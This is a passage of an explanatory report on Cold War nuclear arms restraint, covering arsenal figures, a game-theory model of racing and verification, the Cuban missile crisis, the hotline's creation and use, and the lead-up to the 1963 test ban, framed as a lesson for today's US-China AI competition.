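# Arms Restraint After Shared Nuclear Danger, and What It Implies for AI

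## What were the rivals racing for, and what counts as restraint?

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build more and better nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which began after the Second World War and ended around 1990. The race accelerated after August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and broke the American monopoly. By 1953 both countries had hydrogen bombs, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) estimates were roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. In *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) calculate that the world had built more than 125,000 warheads by 2013, and that these two countries (counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor) built about 97 percent of them.

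Twice during this race, the two governments accepted limits after a shared danger had become vivid. In October 1962 they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. In 1983 scientists warned of nuclear winter, the cooling and darkening of the Earth by smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war, and by the end of the decade the two countries were scrapping missiles. This sequence of events doesn't establish whether the danger caused the restraint. The answer matters for the present contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). If fear led the superpowers to accept limits, a bad enough scare over AI might have a similar effect. If the cause was a balance of forces or better spy satellites, a scare alone would probably achieve little.

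### The arsenals

| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | about 3,350 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | more than 40,700 |
| Start of 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |

The American figures up to 1986 are official. The Department of Energy released the early years in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and the later ones in *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are outsiders' estimates. The 1962 figure comes from Kristensen and Norris's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, and the 1986 figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment. Both current figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count since updated to 2026. These figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which would raise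 the totals to 5,042 and 5,420.

The American and Soviet arsenals peaked almost twenty years apart. The American arsenal peaked in 1967, at 31,255 warheads, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. The world total also peaked then, at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, by the count of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues.

A falling total does not always mean that a government is holding back, either. The combined explosive power of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). By 1986 it had dropped by nearly three-quarters, although the rivalry was intense for most of that time. Some of the decline in the number of weapons came from better engineering. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, point out that bombs with an adjustable yield, which arrived in the 1960s, let planners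 cover a range of targets with fewer bombs.

### Why each side feared falling behind

Both countries relied on deterrence, which means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening retaliation the enemy would find unbearable. The threat depends on how many weapons would survive a surprise attack. So a government with thousands of warheads could still worry that the other side might destroy most of them on the ground.

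Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target, made this worry much worse. Suppose two warheads can destroy one underground missile silo. An attacker with ten warheads on each missile then needs only 200 missiles to threaten 1,000 silos, and whoever shoots first has the advantage. Partly for this reason, both sides kept their weapons ready to launch. Norris and Cochran estimate that about two-thirds of American long-range nuclear forces stood on alert during the Cold War, and that crews could have fired more than 80 percent of Soviet intercontinental missiles within minutes. That readiness made a surprise attack less attractive, but it also left very little time to tell a false alarm from a real attack.

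American estimates of Soviet nuclear forces in the 1970s were alarming. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the United States had about 2,200 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the middle of the decade. The Soviet Union had caught up and was adding about 500 a year, and some intelligence projections had it reaching as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Norris and Cochran later put the number for those years at about 7,000, half the highest projection, even assuming that missiles carried as many warheads as they could or as the treaties' counting rules allowed. But Moscow published virtually nothing about its forces and American agencies disagreed among themselves, so planners who couldn't tell whether to expect 7,000 warheads or 14,000 had some reason to build against the higher number. The American lead in long-range warheads was shrinking in any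 case. The Pentagon's published comparison, which Norris and Cochran reprint, gave the United States 9,200 and the Soviet Union 5,000 at the start of 1979, and 9,000 and 7,000 two years later.

Game theorists describe this kind of predicament with a payoff table. Each country chooses to hold back or to race. In each cell, the American payoff comes first and the Soviet payoff second. The numbers are invented, and for now only their ranking matters.

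| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Moscow holds back, Washington gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Moscow races, Washington gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for Washington either way, and the same is true for Moscow, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by holding back together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not solve it, because each side would do better by breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, still lists it among the obstacles to reducing nuclear risk.

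A crisis would give either government a reason to stop racing on its own only if it made racing together look worse than being left behind, which has a payoff of 1 in the table. Suppose a crisis lowers the payoff of racing together from 2 to 1.5. Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races (1.5 against 1) and to one who holds back (4 against 3), so two frightened governments would keep racing.

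The fright may change the value of a lead. Suppose leaders conclude that an advantage in warheads gains them nothing, because a large nuclear war would ruin the winner too. The payoff for racing while the rival holds back then falls from 4 to 2, so racing yields 2 whatever the rival does. Holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 1 if not. If we treat these numbers as quantities rather than just rankings, holding back is the better bet for any leader who thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. The leader no longer wants to cheat, but still needs some assurance that the rival won't.

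### A scale of restraint

Restraint is any limit that a state accepts on its own weapons, tests or conduct while the rivalry continues. It comes in very different strengths, and the main steps, from weakest to strongest, are these:

- **Better communication:** the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.
- **Limits on testing:** the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
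- **Ceilings on weapons:** the SALT I agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.
- **Actual reductions:** the INF Treaty of 1987, under which both countries destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

A hotline barely counts as restraint. It is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting any weapon. The other three steps on the scale are arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons or their testing. Governments can also act without a treaty, for example by declaring a moratorium, a temporary halt that either side can end at any time.

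A limit that ranks higher on the scale may not have a larger effect, because restricting one part of an arsenal can leave another part unrestricted. SALT I froze the number of launchers, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile. START I, signed in 1991, went further and capped each side's deployed arsenal at 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2017). Yet Kristensen and Norris observed in 2013 that arms control agreements had not required anyone to destroy the warheads themselves, and had not covered warheads in storage or for short-range use.

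The words "while the rivalry continues" also matter, because cuts made after a rival has gone are poor evidence of what rivals will agree to. The American stockpile fell only modestly between 1986 and 1989, from 23,317 warheads to 22,217. By 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, it had halved to 10,979. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues also place the overwhelming majority of the worldwide reduction in the 1990s. New START, the last limit on the two largest arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, according to NTI, a nonprofit that tracks nuclear arsenals. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Kristensen and Korda, *World Nuclear Forces*, 2026).

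### How one side checks the other

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Much of it can be done without that party's permission, from outside its territory, using satellites, seismometers and air sampling. Diplomats call these methods national technical means. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an aircraft can collect radioactive debris from a bomb that exploded in the open air. A small underground explosion is harder to identify because it can resemble an earthquake on a distant seismometer. A warhead in a bunker is even harder to detect, which is a large part of why the treaties counted launchers.

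To settle such cases, a government may want on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors visit the other state's territory. But a visit that proves compliance may also reveal where the weapons are and how well the host has protected them, and a government that relies on secrecy will see it as spying.

The payoff table shows why checking was worthwhile. In a repeated version with the original numbers, the two countries face the same choice every year, each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and both race from then on once either catches the other cheating. A country that cheats undetected for *k* years gets 4 in each of those years and 2 in every year afterwards, while an honest country gets 3 every year. Honesty does at least as well as cheating when *d* to the power *k* is at least one half. If *d* is 0.9, cheating must be detected within six years. If leaders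 are less patient and *d* is 0.7, it must be detected within one. So restraint can hold even between governments that would each like to cheat, provided that detection is quick enough. This assumes that the cheated country can still catch up once it finds out, because late detection is useless if a short head start settles the contest for good.

### What would show that danger caused restraint

The history is usually read as fear leading directly to diplomacy. In its account of the Russian arsenal, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that heavy nuclear testing and the missile crisis "sparked a global conversation" and so led to a period of talks on reducing the risk. That may be right, but it is a causal claim and needs a standard of proof. A danger caused a limit if, without the danger, the two governments would not have accepted the limit, or would have done so much later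 or in a weaker form. Nobody can rerun 1963 without the crisis, so the evidence has to be indirect, and some kinds are much stronger than others.

Timing is the easiest to establish, and it is mainly useful for ruling out causes. If leaders already wanted a limit before a scare, the scare did not give them the idea, although it may have helped them reach an agreement. Negotiations on a test ban, for example, opened in 1958, four years before the missile crisis. A limit that comes after a scare is much weaker evidence that the scare caused it, because other events may have contributed. Between the nuclear winter papers of 1983 and the treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union gained a new leader, among many other changes.

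Leaders' private words carry more weight than their public ones, because a politician may talk about danger in public for reasons that have little to do with fear, such as winning Senate votes for a treaty. Diary entries and records of closed meetings are better evidence, especially if they date from before the decision and give the danger as the reason for a particular concession. Memoirs are weaker evidence because their writers know how events turned out. The evidence is also lopsided in a way that care can't fix, because historians have had far better access to American archives than to Soviet ones.

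There are rival explanations. Both countries may have accepted limits because the weapons cost too much, because satellites had finally made cheating visible, or because they had reached parity, a rough balance in which neither expects a decisive lead. We can separate such explanations by looking for cases where they predict different things. Leaders who feared an accidental war would want faster communication, while those who feared radioactive fallout would want to stop tests in the open air and might not much mind underground ones. Where two explanations predict the same treaty in the same year, the evidence may not be enough to choose between them, and both may be true.

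The most neglected evidence is the scares that did not lead to restraint. Looking only at scares that were followed by restraint makes them seem more effective than they are. In November 1979, a training exercise mistakenly fed into American warning computers looked like a full-scale Soviet missile attack, but it led to no limits on weapons. A scare can also push governments to build more weapons. Kristensen and Norris write that the Cuban missile crisis fueled a build-up of quick-reaction nuclear weapons. The American stockpile grew by more than 5,000 warheads in the five years after the crisis, though programs already under way would have produced some of that growth anyway.

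## What did the Cuban missile crisis teach each side, and how did it lead to the hotline?

The Cuban missile crisis, the best-known near-catastrophe of the Cold War, was a confrontation in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly sent to Cuba. As it ended, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, each wrote that they wanted to limit the arms race. Less than eight months later, their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. But Soviet officials also concluded that they had lost the contest because they had too few long-range missiles. Khrushchev seems to have believed both that the arms race should be limited and that his country needed more weapons.

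### How the missiles reached Cuba

Khrushchev himself devised the missile deployment in the spring of 1962. Of the motives historians have suggested, Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, puts two first. One was the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, but it had more than 500 of shorter range, and moving some of those to Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads that could hit American targets. The other was that Khrushchev expected an American invasion of Cuba. In April 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency had landed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in a failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Khrushchev also resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border, and reasoned that if he had to live with those, Kennedy would have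 to live with missiles in Cuba.

By mid-October about 43,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, along with nuclear missiles that could fly about 1,800 kilometers. American intelligence found the missiles late because officials in Washington had stopped flights by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the middle of Cuba for five weeks. They wanted to avoid more incidents after an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on August 30 and China shot down a Taiwanese one on September 8. The first missiles arrived on September 9, but no American plane photographed them until October 14. Morgan argues that an earlier discovery would have left more time for diplomacy, because work on the launch sites would barely have begun.

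### Thirteen days

Kennedy learned of the photographs on October 16. He debated in secret with a group of advisers for six days, at first leaning toward an air strike. On October 21 General Walter Sweeney, who headed the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, told him that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. The Soviets planned to deploy 36 medium-range missiles, so two to four might have survived, each with a one-megaton warhead. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, announced it on television on October 22, and kept the air strike and an invasion in reserve. The United States assembled 100,000 men and 1,000 aircraft in Florida, according to *The Missiles of October*, an essay Peter Rodman wrote for Commentary twenty years later.

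Soviet ships did not challenge the blockade directly. On Friday, October 26, Khrushchev sent a long, emotional letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A stiffer letter arrived on Saturday morning, with the added demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy and his advisers spent much of that day arguing over which letter to answer. Meanwhile, both governments were losing control of their own forces.

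Around midday a Soviet air-defense crew in eastern Cuba tracked a U-2 flown by Major Rudolph Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on these flights because he thought it would escalate the crisis. But the crew expected an invasion at any moment and feared that Anderson's photographs would guide it. The commanding general was out when they called headquarters, and his deputy gave permission to fire. Their missile killed Anderson. Kennedy had said earlier that he would answer such an attack by striking the battery responsible, but he decided against it because a strike would kill Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was offering a deal.

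The same day, another U-2, on a routine air-sampling flight, strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula, the part of Siberia that faces Alaska. Khrushchev complained about it in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, which misdated the flight by a day. With both countries' forces at combat readiness, he wrote, "an intruding American plane could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber." His concern was reasonable, since the United States had announced that it kept nuclear bombers on continuous patrol.

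The third incident involved four Soviet submarines in Cuban waters, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal the submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but there is no evidence that it reached the captains. Inside the submarines, the temperature rose above 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49 degrees Celsius), and men were fainting.

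The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* gives the familiar version of the story, in which the captain of the submarine B-59 prepared to fire his nuclear torpedo and only a veto by the flotilla's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented it. In Morgan's newer, slightly less alarming account, B-59 had already surfaced with exhausted batteries. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed out into searchlights and warning shots from an American plane, mistook them for an attack, and yelled that he was going down to launch the torpedo. An officer carrying signaling equipment happened to be blocking the ladder, and the brief delay gave Arkhipov time to persuade Savitsky that the Americans were only signaling.

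That evening Kennedy accepted Khrushchev's first offer in a formal letter and met the second demand in secret. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months and asked for an answer within a day. The Presidium, the inner circle of the Soviet leadership, accepted on Sunday, October 28. Kennedy had told the military to be ready to attack on October 29 or 30.

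### Messages that took half a day

The two leaders had no quick way to write to each other. A Soviet messenger delivered Khrushchev's letter of October 26 to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m., about eleven and a half hours later, according to the State Department's note on the copy published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). That was unusually slow, but 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* puts the typical delay for official messages at six hours. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded cables to Moscow through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle.

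So each side improvised ways to communicate. Khrushchev had his second letter read on Moscow radio. Officials cabled Kennedy's answer that night at 8:05 p.m. and, according to the heading of the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), also gave the text to the Soviet embassy and the press. Some messages passed through journalists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* describes how John Scali, an ABC News correspondent, became a participant in the crisis he was covering. Khrushchev may have taken the idea of trading the Jupiters from Walter Lippmann's column in an American newspaper, which he read in translation just after sending his first letter.

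Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on October 27 and gave him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House, according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance the next day. President Kennedy explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him.

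Khrushchev saved hours by broadcasting his demand for the Jupiters, but this made the demand public, and Kennedy was willing to meet it only in private. With a channel that was both fast and confidential, Khrushchev would not have had to choose between speed and secrecy.

### What the leaders knew at the time

Much of what makes the crisis frightening today came to light decades later, so it can't have influenced what Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1963. The table shows what each of them knew when they settled.

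| Event | Kennedy | Khrushchev |
|---|---|---|
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Knew of the loss, but not that a local general had acted without Moscow's permission | Knew that his officers had fired against his instructions |
| U-2 over Chukotka | Knew the same day | Knew by the next day |
| B-59 | Did not know that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo | No sign that he had heard of the captain's outburst |
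| 104 warheads for short-range weapons in Cuba | Did not know | Had sent them |
| Castro's call for a nuclear strike | Did not know | Had advance word of it |

Castro was certain that an invasion was coming, and he dictated a letter urging Khrushchev to answer an invasion with a full-scale nuclear strike on the United States. The letter didn't reach Moscow until the afternoon of October 28, but the Soviet ambassador in Havana had sent a telegram warning of its contents the day before. Khrushchev later told the ambassador that the telegram had "played a role" in his decision to accept Kennedy's terms. Morgan writes that the telegram and the unauthorized shootdown gave Khrushchev the sense that he was losing control of events.

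Kennedy was worried too, and wrote to Khrushchev on October 28 that events had nearly become "unmanageable." But he was unaware of a further danger. American analysts had correctly assumed that the long-range missiles in Cuba had nuclear warheads, but had not realized that the Soviet troops also had smaller ones for use against a landing. The CIA's director showed Kennedy a photograph of a short-range launcher on October 26 and mentioned that it might be nuclear, but nobody followed this up. The Soviet Union later removed the warheads as secretly as it had brought them in. Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, was stunned to learn of the smaller warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992.

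The warheads matter because Kennedy intended to invade if the talks failed. Soviet troops had placed three cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantánamo, each with a 14-kiloton warhead roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Only Moscow was supposed to decide whether to use such weapons, but the warheads had no locks, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched one. Morgan thinks an invasion would probably have led to nuclear use on both sides. His strongest evidence is that Soviet officers had already fired a missile at the U-2 against Moscow's orders, under much less pressure than an invasion would have brought.

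So if fear pushed Kennedy toward restraint in 1963, it was fear of a smaller danger than the one he had actually faced. Khrushchev knew more about that danger. He had assured Kennedy that "any accidental use" of the missiles in Cuba was out of the question, according to a memorandum published by the State Department, but the shootdown showed him how unreliable such an assurance was.

### What they wrote about arms control

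On October 26, Khrushchev sent Kennedy an emotional letter, which the American embassy forwarded as the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He compared the two governments to men pulling on the ends of a rope in which Kennedy had tied "the knot of war." The harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until nobody could untie it. "Armaments bring only disasters," he wrote, and he said the question of weapons would look different if the United States stopped threatening Cuba. But he also called the missiles purely defensive and reminded Kennedy that he had already proposed at the United Nations that all countries disband their armies, an offer Western governments had heard before.

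The passages written on October 28 are more practical. Khrushchev proposed to "continue the exchange of views" on banning nuclear weapons and on general disarmament. Kennedy's answer, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, was warmer: "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress." He wanted to begin with the spread of nuclear weapons and a test ban.

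A test ban was on the agenda before the crisis, which at most made both leaders more willing to work for one. Earlier that October, before he knew of any missiles in Cuba, Kennedy had written in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the two sides were nearer to agreement on nuclear testing than on other issues and should keep at it. When the two men exchanged letters on October 28, Khrushchev also wrote of arms control talks as something to "continue." Both men wrote these letters knowing that the world would read them.

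A private conversation two days later gives a better clue to Khrushchev's state of mind. On October 30 he met Antonín Novotný, the leader of communist Czechoslovakia, in the Kremlin and said that the crisis had brought the Soviet Union to "the verge of war," according to the minutes quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). He said it again later in the meeting. He also described the U-2 as one that "we have shot down," according to the University of Maryland's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), although the Cubans had publicly taken the credit. Khrushchev had a motive to exaggerate here too, because his retreat would look wiser to an ally if war had been close. Still, his private account fits his actions, since he had accepted Kennedy's terms within hours. He told Novotný that the Kremlin had had to act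 very quickly.

### Two opposed lessons

Political scientists use the term "nuclear learning" for a lasting change in leaders' beliefs about nuclear danger, caused by experience or new knowledge. The Cuban missile crisis led to a good deal of nuclear learning, but the United States and the Soviet Union learned different lessons.

Officials in Washington saw the crisis as a success. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, spoke of its "extraordinary pedagogical importance." According to Rodman, the administration concluded that the settlement offered a chance to improve relations with Moscow, which is the lesson people usually remember, but also that the United States had won by applying force gradually and under tight control. Rodman finds the same reasoning, sometimes in the same vocabulary, in the 1965 plans for bombing North Vietnam, where it failed. He was not neutral, since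 he thought Kennedy should have pressed his advantage harder in 1962. But his evidence does show that the crisis made American officials more confident as well as more cautious.

Secrecy encouraged this confidence. The public did not know about the promise on the Jupiter missiles, so Khrushchev seemed to have backed down in return for little more than a pledge not to invade Cuba. For a quarter of a century, Americans drew lessons from a crisis in which toughness seemed to have been enough. Former officials continued to describe the promise as an informal assurance. The National Security Archive dates the first authoritative American admission of a deal to a conference in Moscow in January 1989.

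Soviet officials saw the crisis as a humiliation and blamed the balance of forces. By Rodman's figures, the United States had more than five times as many intercontinental missile launchers as the Soviet Union and more than eight times as many long-range bombers. That November, Vasily Kuznetsov, the first deputy foreign minister, negotiated the removal of Soviet bombers from Cuba with the American envoy John McCloy. In Rodman's version, for which he names no source, Kuznetsov told McCloy, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again!"

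The wording is uncertain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled in a memoir, which appeared in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, that Kuznetsov said Moscow would "never tolerate such humiliation as we suffered in the missile crisis." The two remarks may have been made on separate occasions, and neither account was recorded at the time, but the sentiment is the same in both. Shevchenko adds that for years afterwards, somebody was sure to ask "Remember Cuba?" when anyone in Moscow objected to the cost of more nuclear weapons.

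Soviet officials learned from the Cuban missile crisis that holding back while a rival races, already the worst result in the payoff table, was even worse than they had thought. That gave them a reason to race, even if they also feared war. According to Shevchenko, Soviet generals had wanted to match the American arsenal before the crisis, but Khrushchev had resisted because he also wanted to spend money on consumer goods. The crisis settled the argument in the generals' favor, and a long Soviet build-up followed.

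Khrushchev held both views. In December 1962, answering critics of his retreat who had called the United States a paper tiger, he pointed out that the tiger had "atomic teeth." In his memoirs he concluded that the Soviet Union needed long-range missiles. Shevchenko recalls that by 1963 Khrushchev had also come to respect Kennedy and to credit him with improving relations. These lessons had little time to take effect, because the two men who had learned most directly from the crisis were both out of office within two years. Kennedy was already dead by October 1964, when Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev from power, partly over what Shevchenko calls the "disgrace" of Cuba.

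### From an old idea to a signed agreement

A direct link between the capitals was one measure that suited both lessons, because it might prevent an accidental war without requiring either side to give up any missiles. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the idea to 1958 and calls the economist Thomas Schelling its most persistent advocate. Schelling partly credited *Red Alert*, a thriller in which a rogue American general launches a nuclear attack, for the idea. The magazine editor Jess Gorkin lobbied Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev in person, but officials in both countries objected, and no hotline had been set up before the crisis.

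By early 1962 the proposal had entered the official talks. Both governments had submitted draft treaties on general disarmament to a committee of eighteen nations, and the drafts included a rapid communications link between heads of state. This did not help much, because the link was now part of a plan to abolish nearly all weapons, and the two sides were far from agreeing on that plan.

The crisis changed that within weeks. On December 12, 1962, the United States gave the same committee a working paper that proposed a communications link as a measure in its own right. The paper stressed how easily one state can misread another's behavior, especially in a crisis, and see provocation where there was none. The Soviet Union agreed the following spring. Kennedy recommended the link in a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, and on June 20 the two countries signed a memorandum in Geneva.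 The line opened on August 30.

By the standard set out in the previous section, the hotline is a fairly strong case of danger causing an agreement. The idea had been around for more than four years, and both governments had written it into draft treaties. Yet they adopted it only after a crisis in which slow messages had been an obvious problem, and then they did so quickly. Miller describes the policymakers behind it as frightened, and fear of an accidental war should lead to better communication and nothing more. Very little stood in the way, since the hotline required no inspectors and either side could ignore a message it disliked. Because it limited no weapons, we can't tell from it whether the same fear was strong enough to make either country give up something it valued.

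### How the link worked

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, machines that print text sent over a wire, not a red telephone on the president's desk. The American end was in the Pentagon. The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, let the operators coordinate their work and served as a backup if the cable failed.

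Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated the messages. The two governments exchanged machines so that each capital could print both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabets. At a typical speed of 66 words a minute, the machines would have taken roughly 45 minutes to print Khrushchev's letter of October 26, which was about 3,000 words long.

The messages had to be secret, but neither government wanted to show the other how its own codes worked. They used a commercial Norwegian machine and a method called the one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each character as five on-or-off pulses. The sender's machine reads a paper tape punched with random pulses and reverses the message pulses wherever the tape has a hole. The receiver's machine holds an identical tape and reverses the same pulses again, which restores the message. If the tape is truly random and nobody reuses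 it, an eavesdropper has no pattern to use to decode the message. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them to the other capital through its embassy.

The designers chose text over speech for several reasons. A leader on the telephone has to answer at once, through an interpreter, and may give offense by a tone of voice or a careless phrase. Text allows time for accurate translation and advice, and it leaves a record of what each side said. Kennedy and Khrushchev had reason to appreciate this. Morgan writes that their only meeting as leaders, in Vienna in June 1961, left each with a vivid but distorted impression of the other.

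The hotline would have been only a partial help in October 1962, because it connected the two leaders with each other, and the worst moments of the crisis came from breakdowns between the leaders and their own forces. It would have shortened the exchange of letters by most of a day, and Washington could have told Moscow at once that the U-2 over Chukotka had strayed off course. It would not have saved Major Anderson, because Kennedy and Khrushchev did not disagree about the attack on his plane, and the Soviet general who approved it was disobeying Khrushchev. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung cites the submarine B-59 as an example of why direct communication mattered, but a message to the Kremlin would not have reached the submarine's captain, who was out of contact with Moscow.

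### What the hotline could and could not do

The hotline faced its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. The superpowers backed opposite sides, and President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in six days. Some of these served the hotline's purpose of preventing misunderstandings. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, on June 8, Johnson told Kosygin that the American planes heading for the area were only going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war.

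Two days later Kosygin used the line to make a threat. Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and he rejected Johnson's report that the fighting there was ending. If Israel did not stop within hours, he wrote, the Soviet Union would act on its own, and "these actions may bring us into a clash." Johnson assured him that the United States was pressing Israel to stop, and moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. A cease-fire took hold the same day.

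Miller concludes from this episode that governments will use a hotline for whatever purpose they have. It can deliver a threat as efficiently as a reassurance. President Jimmy Carter said he used it to send the toughest message of his presidency to Moscow, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A government can also use it to deceive, and an urgent personal message from a head of state may be more persuasive than the same falsehood from an ambassador. Miller cites a study of nuclear risks that concluded hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved. In 1962 both leaders did want that, and they reached a settlement despite very poor communications.

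Schelling advocated the hotline but warned that it could do harm. Leaders who write directly to each other may act before hearing what their own diplomats know. A fast channel also puts pressure on leaders to reply quickly when waiting might be safer.

The equipment was also fragile. The cable crossed several countries near ground level, and a farmer in Finland once cut it with a plow. On September 30, 1971, the two governments agreed to replace it with satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. A companion agreement signed the same day covered nuclear accidents and other events that the other side might misunderstand, such as certain missile launches, and called for using the hotline in urgent cases. The original memorandum had set up the line without requiring either government to send anything on it. The governments added fax in 1984 and email later. Miller quotes experts who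 doubted that the link would survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear attack, although Schelling wanted it partly for stopping a war that had already begun.

Many other governments have copied the hotline, some of them slowly. The superpowers needed eight months in 1963, but Miller notes that the hotline between the United States and China took nearly three decades to put in place. Those two countries announced a channel for AI incidents only in September 2026.

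## Why was a limited test ban agreed in 1963?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, unlike the hotline, required both superpowers to give up something they valued. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on August 5, 1963, and agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. They signed less than ten months after the missile crisis, but they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain had offered a treaty with nearly the same text, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Khrushchev changed his mind over the next ten months, and the crisis is only one possible reason.

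### Fallout and the movement against testing

Public pressure for a test ban began with an accident at the end of February 1954, when the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The testers expected about 8 megatons and got 15. Wind carried the radioactive debris, or fallout, for hundreds of miles, and some landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, consider it certain that radiation played a part. A military analysis that May concluded a bomb of this size would make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

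The nuclear powers went on testing, and Burr and Montford count 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, denied that fallout harmed anyone, though its own studies were raising questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into food. In 2001 a government study tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

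Protest influenced governments mainly because they worried about their reputations. In an interview collected by ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, the American negotiator and interpreter Alexander Akalovsky remembered big demonstrations in England and smaller ones in the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," and thought accepting a test moratorium might put the Russians in an awkward position. Moscow saw the same opportunity and acted first, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it had stopped testing. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, then warned colleagues that the United States could lose major allies, including Japan and Britain, if it did nothing about arms control.

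Much of this, but not all, was a contest for good publicity. In a private meeting that August, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, a firm opponent of a ban and former chairman of the Commission, that the Commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future."

### A moratorium without inspectors

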